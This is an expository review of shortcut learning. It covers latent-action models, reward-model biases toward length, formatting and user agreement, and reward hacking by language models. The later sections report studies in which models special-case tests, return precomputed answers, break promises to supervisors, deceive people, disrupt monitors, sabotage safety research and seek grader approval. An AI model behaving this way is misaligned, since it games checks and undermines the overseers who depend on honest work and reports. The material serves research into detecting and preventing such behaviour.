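### Latent actions that copy the next frame

The difference between encoding and relying also matters in robotics, where researchers want to learn from videos that do not record what the robot or person was trying to do. A latent-action model uses two networks. One receives the current frame $o$ and the next frame $o'$, and summarises the change between them as a short list of numbers $z$, the latent action. The other receives $o$ and $z$ and predicts the next frame, $\hat{o}'$. Training minimises the prediction error

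$$\lVert o' - \hat{o}' \rVert^2.$$

The designers hope that $z$ will describe the movement, so they can use it in place of a recorded action when they train a robot. But the first network receives the target, $o'$, as input and can pass parts of its appearance through $z$.

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) used a linear model in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* to study whether latent actions capture controlled movement or irrelevant changes. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) extended that analysis in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*. They proved that when the surroundings change in ways the current frame does not determine, a linear model can reach its lowest loss only if $z$ carries information about the new surroundings, because the second network has no other source for it. The proof does not cover the nonlinear models used in practice, so they also tested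 one, called LAPA.

They used robot videos and copies in which a program had replaced the robot with a different simulated one making the same movement. They gave the first network a current frame with the original robot and a next frame with the replacement. If $z$ described only the movement, the second network should have drawn the original robot in its new position. It drew something closer to the replacement. The picture was 7.3 decibels worse than usual as a prediction of the original robot's next frame, or roughly five times the squared error. When compared with the replacement's next frame, it was only 1.9 decibels worse than the model's normal predictions for videos of that robot.

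Changing what went into $z$ changed the prediction, so the model relies on this information as well as encoding it. The test is artificial, though, because robots do not change bodies between frames. A model that accurately encoded every change would also have encoded this one.

Lee and colleagues then trained models from scratch on the robot videos and measured how well linear regression could recover the robot arm's movement from $z$. On a scale where always guessing the average scores 1, the ordinary model's error was 0.419. The error fell to 0.120 when they also trained the model to predict the recorded actions, which is unsurprising because the test measures recovery of part of the same information. Replacing pixels with frozen DINOv2 representations reduced the error to 0.315 without action labels. Both changes also stopped the model from favouring the replacement robot in the swap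 test.

Dai, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *ConLA*, found the same kind of copying in models trained on videos of people handling objects. When they applied a latent action from one clip to a picture from another, LAPA reproduced some of the first clip's appearance. Their remedy sorts clips into 174 action categories and gives clips in the same category similar latent actions. It also reverses pairs of frames to separate motion from appearance, because reversal changes the motion but leaves most of the appearance the same.

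After pretraining on these videos and fine-tuning on a small set of robot recordings, the robot succeeded in 64.6% of simulated attempts, compared with 52.1% for LAPA. Dai and colleagues emphasise that this also beat the 63.5% of a model pretrained on real robot actions, but with only 96 attempts per model, the difference is one success (62 versus 61). The improvement over LAPA is 12 successes, and the average success rate on a real robot also rose, from 32.3% to 48.2%. Some of the gain may come from the category labels, which LAPA did not have. Adding the part of the method that uses them raised the simulated success rate to 58.4%, about half of the improvement.

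## Reward models that score length and agreement

A program that rotates a photograph can record the angle, but it has no such record of how good a language model's answer is. Developers therefore ask people, or another AI model, which of two answers is better. They train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to get high scores from it. Length, formatting and agreement with the user help predict the choices, and reward models have learned to give higher scores for them.

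### From pairs of answers to a score

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. Each training example contains a prompt, the answer the rater preferred, $y_w$, and the one the rater rejected, $y_l$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for analysing paired comparisons, converts the two scores into a probability that the rater prefers $y_w$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}.$$

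The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1.

Suppose raters chose the longer answer in 70% of pairs. A reward model that only counts words would match their choices 70% of the time. If it scores the longer answer 0.85 points higher, its loss is 0.61, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The raters may have preferred longer answers because they contained more useful information, but the model rewards padding just as much.

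In the next stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the language model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a copy from before this stage. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from the copy's, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

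Training can turn raters' moderate preference for agreement into a strong tendency in the language model. Suppose the model starts by agreeing with a mistaken user in 20% of its answers, and that agreeing adds one point to the score. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a one-point difference means raters prefer the agreeing answer 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, which raises the share of agreeing answers to 65%. With $\beta = 0.25$, the share reaches 93%.

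In this procedure, the raters' preferences are a proxy for quality, and the reward model's score is a proxy for those preferences. Raters may like flattery, and the reward model may also give too much weight to a feature they liked only slightly. The language model can then write answers unlike any the raters compared, and the score may not predict well which of those they would choose. Researchers call it over-optimisation when training keeps raising the score after the answers have stopped improving.

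### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied length in three datasets. WebGPT contains people's comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical answers ranked by readers' votes. In RLCD, a program produced the better and worse answers by giving a language model different instructions. The table shows how often the longer answer was preferred, how accurate a reward model was, and what happened when the researchers trained a language model on its scores. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

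| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Reward model accuracy | Average length before and after | Reward gain due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 100 → 230 | 98% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 203 → 257 | 47% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 59 → 94 | 73% |

On WebGPT, the reward model beat the rule "choose the longer answer" by only about 6 points. The last column comes from comparing answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, the scores of these answers hardly changed, so almost all of the gain came from writing longer answers. Stack's answers were already close to the length limit, so they had less room to get longer.

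Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58% and 63% for the learned reward model. The judges may favour long answers, but this doesn't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave even longer answers on these two datasets, yet won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Training for length must have changed the answers in other ways that the judges liked.

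By 2026, some reward models had the opposite bias, against longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. They paired an incorrect answer first with a short correct answer, averaging 171 words, and then with a padded version of it, averaging 477. The oldest model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, trained on data selected to remove the preference for length, chose it less often when it was padded. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports that ordinary reward models gave lower scores to longer mathematical answers.

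The direction of length bias can vary even within one model. Skywork-Llama-8B, a leading reward model, penalised padding in mathematics but tended to give longer answers higher scores across RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark. The correlation between length and score was 0.27, though some of the longer answers may have been better.

### Formatting and other stylistic cues

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared answers with copies that had one kind of formatting removed. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the one with emojis 86.75% of the time. A reward model trained on a large mixture of public datasets scored the bold version higher 95.5% of the time, but the emoji version higher only 15% of the time.

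They also showed how little data can create such a bias. They removed every answer containing a list from a dataset, then added pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list. About 500 of these pairs, 0.7% of the data, raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. The rest of the data had no lists, so it had no examples to counteract the new ones.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models' preferences with people's. They used a language model to rewrite answers to be longer, vaguer, more technical, more flattering or arranged as lists. The model then rewrote each answer back, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of three human raters on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon but was only about 15% for lists, which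 people liked too.

The training data was part of the cause. When only one of two answers had a list, raters had chosen the one with the list 65.5% of the time, close to the 70% in the invented example. For jargon the figure was only 54.4%, yet reward models favoured jargon much more than people did. A slight imbalance in the data can therefore become a stronger preference in the model.

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes these biases as shortcut learning. Its method penalises similarity and correlation involving several named cues at once, including length, vocabulary and flattery. The method scored 71.0% on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models choose the better of two answers despite differences in style. The best alternative listed in the paper scored 70.1%. On the benchmark's hardest level, the method scored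 46.9%, which is worse than guessing, while another model scored 53.0%.

Benchmarks can contain the same cues. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for features that distinguish preferred from rejected answers in RewardBench 2. In one of the benchmark's six subsets, nine of the ten strongest features were properties such as length and formatting rather than particular words. A reward model could use these properties to raise its score, although the analysis did not test whether any model does.

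### Agreement with the user

To test for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The best of the five models favoured the wrong answer 24% of the time and the worst 63%. These errors are clearer evidence of a shortcut than ordinary mistakes would be, because the model had ranked the correct answer highest without the suggestion.

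In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied how this bias passes from raters to a language model. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average and less common on the others, as their theory predicts.

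They also proved that raters can usually prefer agreement without producing a reward model that favours it on average. Bradley-Terry scores depend on the logarithm of the odds, which gives great weight to lopsided choices. Suppose an agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine-tenths of comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the rest. Raters choose it 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are

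$$0.9\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx -0.09.$$

The learned reward therefore favours correction slightly. Strong optimisation can still increase agreement if a few agreeing answers have exceptionally high scores.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from AI models following explicit rules could avoid inheriting human biases. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It describes a reward model trained on the preferences of Gemma, an AI model that was following Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though those principles explicitly discourage it.

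### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, over April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27, the company had concluded the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on April 28, which took about 24 hours.

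In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The other changes included more recent data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

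Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The combined model also did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style and did not identify sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test that specifically measured sycophancy, although its published guidelines for the model discouraged it. The company released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

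The user trial was not an independent check on the new reward signal, because it also relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would probably do well on both the reward signal and the trial. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

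The account is good evidence about what OpenAI's tests missed, but weaker evidence about the cause. The company called its explanation an early assessment and published no results from retraining the model without the new signal. It also didn't say how it converted the ratings into a reward.

### Controlling length

*DynaCF* (2026) notes that many remedies depend on cues that researchers have already identified. Length is the easiest cue to target because a program can count it. Singhal and colleagues discarded preference pairs until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often. On WebGPT, this removed the reward model's bias towards length but cut its accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, most of the bias remained. The results were best on Stack, where the language model's answers were shorter after training than before, and AI judges preferred them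 to the standard method's answers 57% of the time.

Subtracting a length penalty from the reward worked less well. Training failed on two of the three datasets, and on the third the answers became shorter but worse. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting, so that they could discard the second. Its preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and its preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. Deleting every pair with either kind of formatting also reduced the bias, but it removed 57% of the data and produced a weaker reward model.

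Fein and colleagues corrected reward models after training. They measured how a model's internal activity differed, on average, between padded and concise answers, then removed that component before the model calculated its score. When they used the corrected models to choose the best of 64 answers to mathematics questions, the link between length and score almost disappeared, and average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same method reduced the models' penalty for answers that expressed uncertainty.

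But removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a reward model and a length penalty, repeating each experiment four times. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in accuracy occurred without the penalty.

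Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to hedging. Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" make an answer longer, and reward models already tend to give lower scores to answers that contain them. In tests by Fein and colleagues, adding such a phrase to a correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Pressure to write less may therefore have made answers sound more certain. This explains the rise in confidence better than the loss of accuracy, which might also have occurred because shorter answers left less room to work out the facts.

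Testing a reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot rule out such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues proved this by constructing cases that look identical on the test answers but differ once a language model trains on the reward: in one the remedy works, and in another it strengthens a different bias. They recommend training a language model, or having it choose among many answers, and measuring the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of the results. None of the 30 published studies they reviewed reported enough to show that one bias had been removed without another replacing it.

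### Changing the preference pairs

Developers can also add training pairs that contradict the shortcut. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote rejected answers to make them longer, vaguer or more flattering, and left the preferred answers unchanged. This method requires developers to name each cue and to have a language model that can add it without changing much else. Training on these pairs reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

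Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and sycophancy less often, so the new pairs made them favour both too rarely.

Retraining can also make a reward model rely more on a cue that the new pairs leave out. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model that other researchers had retrained to reduce several biases, but not formatting bias. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

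Singhal and colleagues tried a method that does not require anyone to name a cue. They paired an answer to each question with an answer to a different question, and labelled the relevant answer as better even if it was poor. This weakened the link between length and reward on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. But a language model trained with the new reward still wrote longer answers than before training, and on RLCD its answers were even longer than with the standard reward. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses pairs of answers that raters judged equally good, choosing those most likely to reduce the reward model's reliance on irrelevant features.

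### Ensembles and penalties for drift

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for example by averaging them. Nobody needs to know the cue, but the method works best if the models make different mistakes. Tests by Fein and colleagues suggest that they do for some biases. The oldest of the five models tested favoured padding in mathematics while several newer ones penalised it, so averaging might cancel part of the effect. But all five preferred wrong answers stated directly to wrong answers with a hedge, and all five sometimes sided with mistaken users. Averaging cannot remove a bias that every model shares. The researchers did not test the five as an ensemble, so this evidence is indirect, and combining them might strengthen some other bias.

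The drift penalty in the training objective can also be used without knowing the cue. It keeps the trained model close to the original language model, which limits the damage if the original behaves acceptably. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, average answer length fell from 230 tokens to 120 on WebGPT but only from 257 to 250 on Stack, and it rose slightly on RLCD. AI judges preferred answers from training with the tripled penalty to those from standard training only 43–45% of the time.

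The stronger penalty limited how much the language model could exploit the reward, but the reward still favoured length. On WebGPT, longer answers still accounted for about 85% of the gain in score, and on RLCD their share rose from 73% to 81%. The researchers did not measure whether other biases, such as overconfidence, became stronger.

### When length or agreement is deserved

Removing a cue completely is not always the right goal. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for long ones. A reward model whose scores don't correlate with length could therefore undervalue useful detail. Fein and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping an answer's correctness fixed and changing only its length, but this is much harder for an essay or personal advice than for a mathematics question.

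Agreement is harder than length to separate from quality, because agreeing is correct whenever the user is correct. In tests by Fein and colleagues, one reward model favoured the user's answer 99.6% of the time when it was correct and 58.3% of the time when it was wrong. They tried to remove the preference for agreement the way they had removed the preference for length, but could not reduce harmful agreement without also reducing helpful agreement or causing other problems.

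Shapira and colleagues propose penalising agreement only when the user's belief is false. They calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from making the language model more sycophantic than it was at the start. In the earlier example, where agreement earned one extra point, the penalty would be one point. They have not tested this penalty in training. It also requires a program that can detect both agreement and false beliefs. Such a program could work for arithmetic, but a user asking whether to leave a job may have no belief that anyone can mark as true or false.

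## Automatic graders that can be satisfied without doing the task

A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, though it cannot judge advice about leaving a job. Developers now train language models on many tasks that a program can check and use the result as the reward, often without a reward model, so raters' fondness for length and flattery does not affect the score. But a model can sometimes pass the check without doing the work, and if this happens during training, the reward makes it more likely to happen again. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model obtains a high reward through behaviour its designers did not want.

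### Rewards from tests and grading models

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a function that should compute Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Three tests check that the function returns 0 for position 0, 1 for position 1 and 55 for position 10. The reward is 1 if all three pass and 0 otherwise.

A function that returns 0 for position 0, 1 for position 1 and 55 for everything else also earns a reward of 1. It does no arithmetic, and it returns 55 for position 5, where the correct answer is 5. Programmers call this special-casing the tests. More tests would catch this function, but any list of tests leaves some inputs unchecked. A model that can read or edit files on the computer may also be able to look up the expected answers or change the tests.

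Whether a model learns such a trick depends partly on how hard the honest solution is. In a common training method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem. Seven honest ones fail, and one special-cases the tests and passes. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the trick scores about 2.6 and each honest attempt about −0.4. On an easy problem that all eight attempts pass, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group, whether or not one attempt cheated.

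In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained models on programming problems with deliberately weak tests. Hacking became more consistent when they switched to harder problems, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve only about 5%.

For tasks that no program can check, developers use another language model as the grader. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first tried two rewards, a score for how concerning the findings were and a pass or fail grade. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. A grader that compared two investigations of the same model was harder to exploit, but they also had to include models with nothing to find to keep false alarms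 low. With both changes, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

Measurements since 2025 suggest that models are not always robust to over-optimisation on code. The textbook gives this robustness as the reason most developers don't use a learned reward model for code.

### Measured rates

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports how often an early version of OpenAI's o3 hacked on two collections of tasks. It did so in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, which consists mainly of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench problem, it hacked in every run. In one example, a task asked for a faster program, and o3 wrote code that found the correct answer the scoring program had already calculated and returned that answer.

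METR suggests the difference arose because o3 could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran the model with different software. The model received no reward in any of these runs, so they show habits it learned in training.

The true rates may be higher. On RE-Bench, the researchers read the runs with implausibly high scores, and on HCAST they had another model flag suspicious runs. When they tried both methods on an older model's runs, they found five hacks in total, but only two were found by both methods.

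They also tested whether instructions helped. They ran one RE-Bench task 20 times with each of five prompts and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to hack. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

| Sentence added to the task | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
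| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The table shows that plain instructions were far from enough, but the difference between 80% and 95% is only three runs, too few to show that the first instruction backfired.

Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects similar findings about models from 2026. METR reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. The software company Cursor used a model to review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out. Transluce, a research organisation, checked coding sessions with real users for false claims of success and attempts to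 weaken oversight, and rated nearly 2% of the sessions as severe. In July, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

These percentages measure different things. METR's 80% counts all attempts, including failed ones, while Cursor's 63% counts only successful runs. Rogero's overview collects cases of cheating, so it provides little evidence of how often models solve tasks honestly. The rates range from 0.7% to 80%, so they evidently depend a great deal on the choice of task.

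Benchmarks with impossible tests make it easier to decide what counts as cheating. In *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), the tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass them only by breaking the instructions. Anthropic now runs a similar check before release, using a security exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits. It added the check after concluding that its earlier audits had given no warning of severe misbehaviour.

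It is unclear whether stronger models hack more. According to Rogero, stronger models hacked more on *ImpossibleBench* (except for Claude models) and in Cursor's tests (except for GPT models), but *SpecBench* (2026) found less hacking among more capable models. Another benchmark found that models that behaved well on standard tasks could start hacking on harder versions. This may explain part of the disagreement, since fewer tasks are hard for a stronger model, and it has less to gain from cheating on the easier ones.

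### Flawed tests and unclear instructions

Some apparent hacking may be the evaluator's fault. On one RE-Bench task, the instructions allowed only a few operations, and models often used forbidden ones. METR left this task out of its count because the models might have forgotten the rule. On another task, METR did count it as hacking when models wrote code to read answers that they wrongly assumed were on the computer. Cursor's figure raises a similar question, because programmers often look up existing solutions, and whether that is cheating depends on the rules they were given.

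A model might also treat a test as a game in which an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. This is most plausible for security exercises, where hacking is the assignment. METR asked o3 afterwards whether its actions had matched the user's intentions. On some tasks it reliably answered yes, but for the program that returned the precalculated answer, it answered no 10 times out of 10. Its no answers show that o3 could recognise the behaviour as unwanted, though they don't show what caused it.

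METR paid human testers more for higher scores and knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. But the testers had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR occasionally saw.

Accounting for flawed tests and unclear rules could therefore lower some of the counts considerably, but these problems don't explain why o3 planned to hack in at least 70% of runs even when the prompt explicitly forbade it. METR acknowledges that the prompt about Alzheimer's research was somewhat contrived, so o3 might behave differently if the stakes seemed real.

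### From one trick to wider misbehaviour

A model that special-cases tests produces bad code, but the harm is limited. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, Anthropic, November 2025) reported a more worrying result. The researchers gave a model knowledge of certain hacks, either through its instructions or by training it on documents that described them. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process on which the hacks worked.

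After learning to hack, the model also behaved badly in tests unrelated to passing code checks. Rogero recounts that it deceived people, disrupted monitoring and sabotaged safety research much more often. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad misbehaviour that results from narrow training.

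Changing the training instructions to allow hacking greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour that followed, though the model could still learn to hack. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. A plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for hacking against its developers' wishes learns to disregard those wishes, whereas a model with permission learns only to follow an odd instruction. The hack and its reward are the same in both cases, so the reward does not determine what else the model learns, just as the contrastive loss did not determine whether an encoder kept colour or shape. Rogero adds that nobody understands well why the method works and that later research has found gaps in it.

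Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried a similar procedure on four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. When the instructions described the hacks and included a request not to use them, all four models learned to hack under most settings. When the descriptions came only from about 70,000 invented documents that the models had been trained on, the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

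The wider misbehaviour was less consistent. The table shows the Olmo models that had learned about the hacks from documents, with two training runs for each size. The overall score is an average over six tests.

| Model | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
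| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

In the first run, 10.8 of the 12.8 points came from the test about framing a colleague, so calling the misbehaviour "broad" overstates it. To separate the effect of hacking from that of training in general, Golechha and colleagues also trained models on the same tasks with the hacks disabled. Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more than its comparison model. The result for Olmo 7B was less clear, because its comparison model had also become more prone to misbehaviour.

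The documents could also be part of the cause, because they raised the overall score of two of the four models before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues found no such effect at Anthropic. The replication therefore supports the claim that learning to hack can lead to other misbehaviour, but not that it usually does. The open models were smaller than Anthropic's and may have been more likely to memorise the hacks as fixed procedures.

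Golechha and colleagues also noticed that the penalty for drifting from the original model had an unwelcome effect. Models trained with the penalty still learned to hack, but they more often described solving the problem properly in their written reasoning.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Hacking can be a narrow habit. For example, a model might always skip difficult tests without any internal representation of how it is graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for a more general tendency, reward-seeking, in which a model does whatever it expects its grader to reward. Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

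*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* changes what a model expects and measures whether its behaviour changes too. It trains two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards one programming style and users prefer another, while in the second copy's documents these preferences are swapped. The documents describe only these preferences and never how AI models behave, so neither copy can simply imitate behaviour it has read about.

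If $f$ is the first style, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other party, the measure is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $R$ is the share of programs written in style $f$. The first term is for the copy whose grader prefers $f$, and the second is for the copy whose grader prefers the alternative. The result is positive for a model that sides with the grader, negative for one that sides with the other party and zero for one that ignores both. The preferences have to conflict because, in early trials with only one party, models inferred that the others would want the same thing.

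The researchers tested versions of o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run aimed at improving its abilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership more than earlier ones did. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between users and the leadership, or between either of them and an invented European law. The increase therefore seems specific to the grader.

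They then used the method on a question of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not complete its task without it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it was given any documents, so documents about a grader that rewards completion changed little. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty almost eliminated the behaviour. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below where it started, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The gap between the two sets is therefore more informative than the individual percentages.

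To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models with known tendencies. They trained three models, each to please a particular party, and on a set of short Python tasks each had its largest gaps in that party's favour. A model that Redwood Research had trained to hack had a gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. A second hacking model changed much less, which is consistent with Redwood's view that it had learned hacking less thoroughly.

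Counting how often a model mentions its grader in its written reasoning is simpler, but it would hardly have distinguished two versions of o3, which did so in 30% and 32% of runs on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. A model can also mention its grader without this affecting what it does, just as an encoder can contain a camera trace that has no effect on its other uses. Anthropic has looked inside its models instead. Højmark and colleagues report from its system cards that a monitor found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training runs of Claude Opus 4.8 in which neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. This is stronger evidence because it shows that the model was using the representation.

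The o3 result is limited because the documents were artificial, the strength of the trend varied between tests, and safety training might have changed the outcome in the released model. It may also not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this to refute the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does not always produce reward-seeking.

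### Why more varied training may not help

Researchers weakened many shortcuts in vision by varying the cues they relied on, such as the colours of a photograph. Varying the coding tasks can similarly remove a trick that works on only one kind of task, but the grader's preferences still matter because they determine the reward on every task.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues propose a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They want researchers to be able to test what have so far been mostly qualitative arguments about these pressures.

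*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the same question with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread by natural selection. In a simplified case, each answer $a$ has a probability $p(a)$, a reward $r(a)$ and a trait score $s(a)$, which is 1 if the answer shows the trait and 0 if it does not. If a training step multiplies each probability by $r(a)/\bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward, the share of answers with the trait changes by

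$$\Delta \bar s = \sum_a p(a)\left(\frac{r(a)}{\bar r}-1\right)s(a) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,s)}{\bar r}.$$

Suppose 20% of answers involve reasoning about the grader, and these pass 60% of the time, while the others pass 50% of the time. The average reward is 0.52 and the covariance is 0.016, so one step raises the share from 20% to about 23%. The share can rise even if the reward function doesn't measure this trait and the trait isn't what makes the answers pass. In an experiment with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, the reward depended only on the quality of the action, but traits that accompanied high-quality actions still spread and traits that accompanied poor ones declined.

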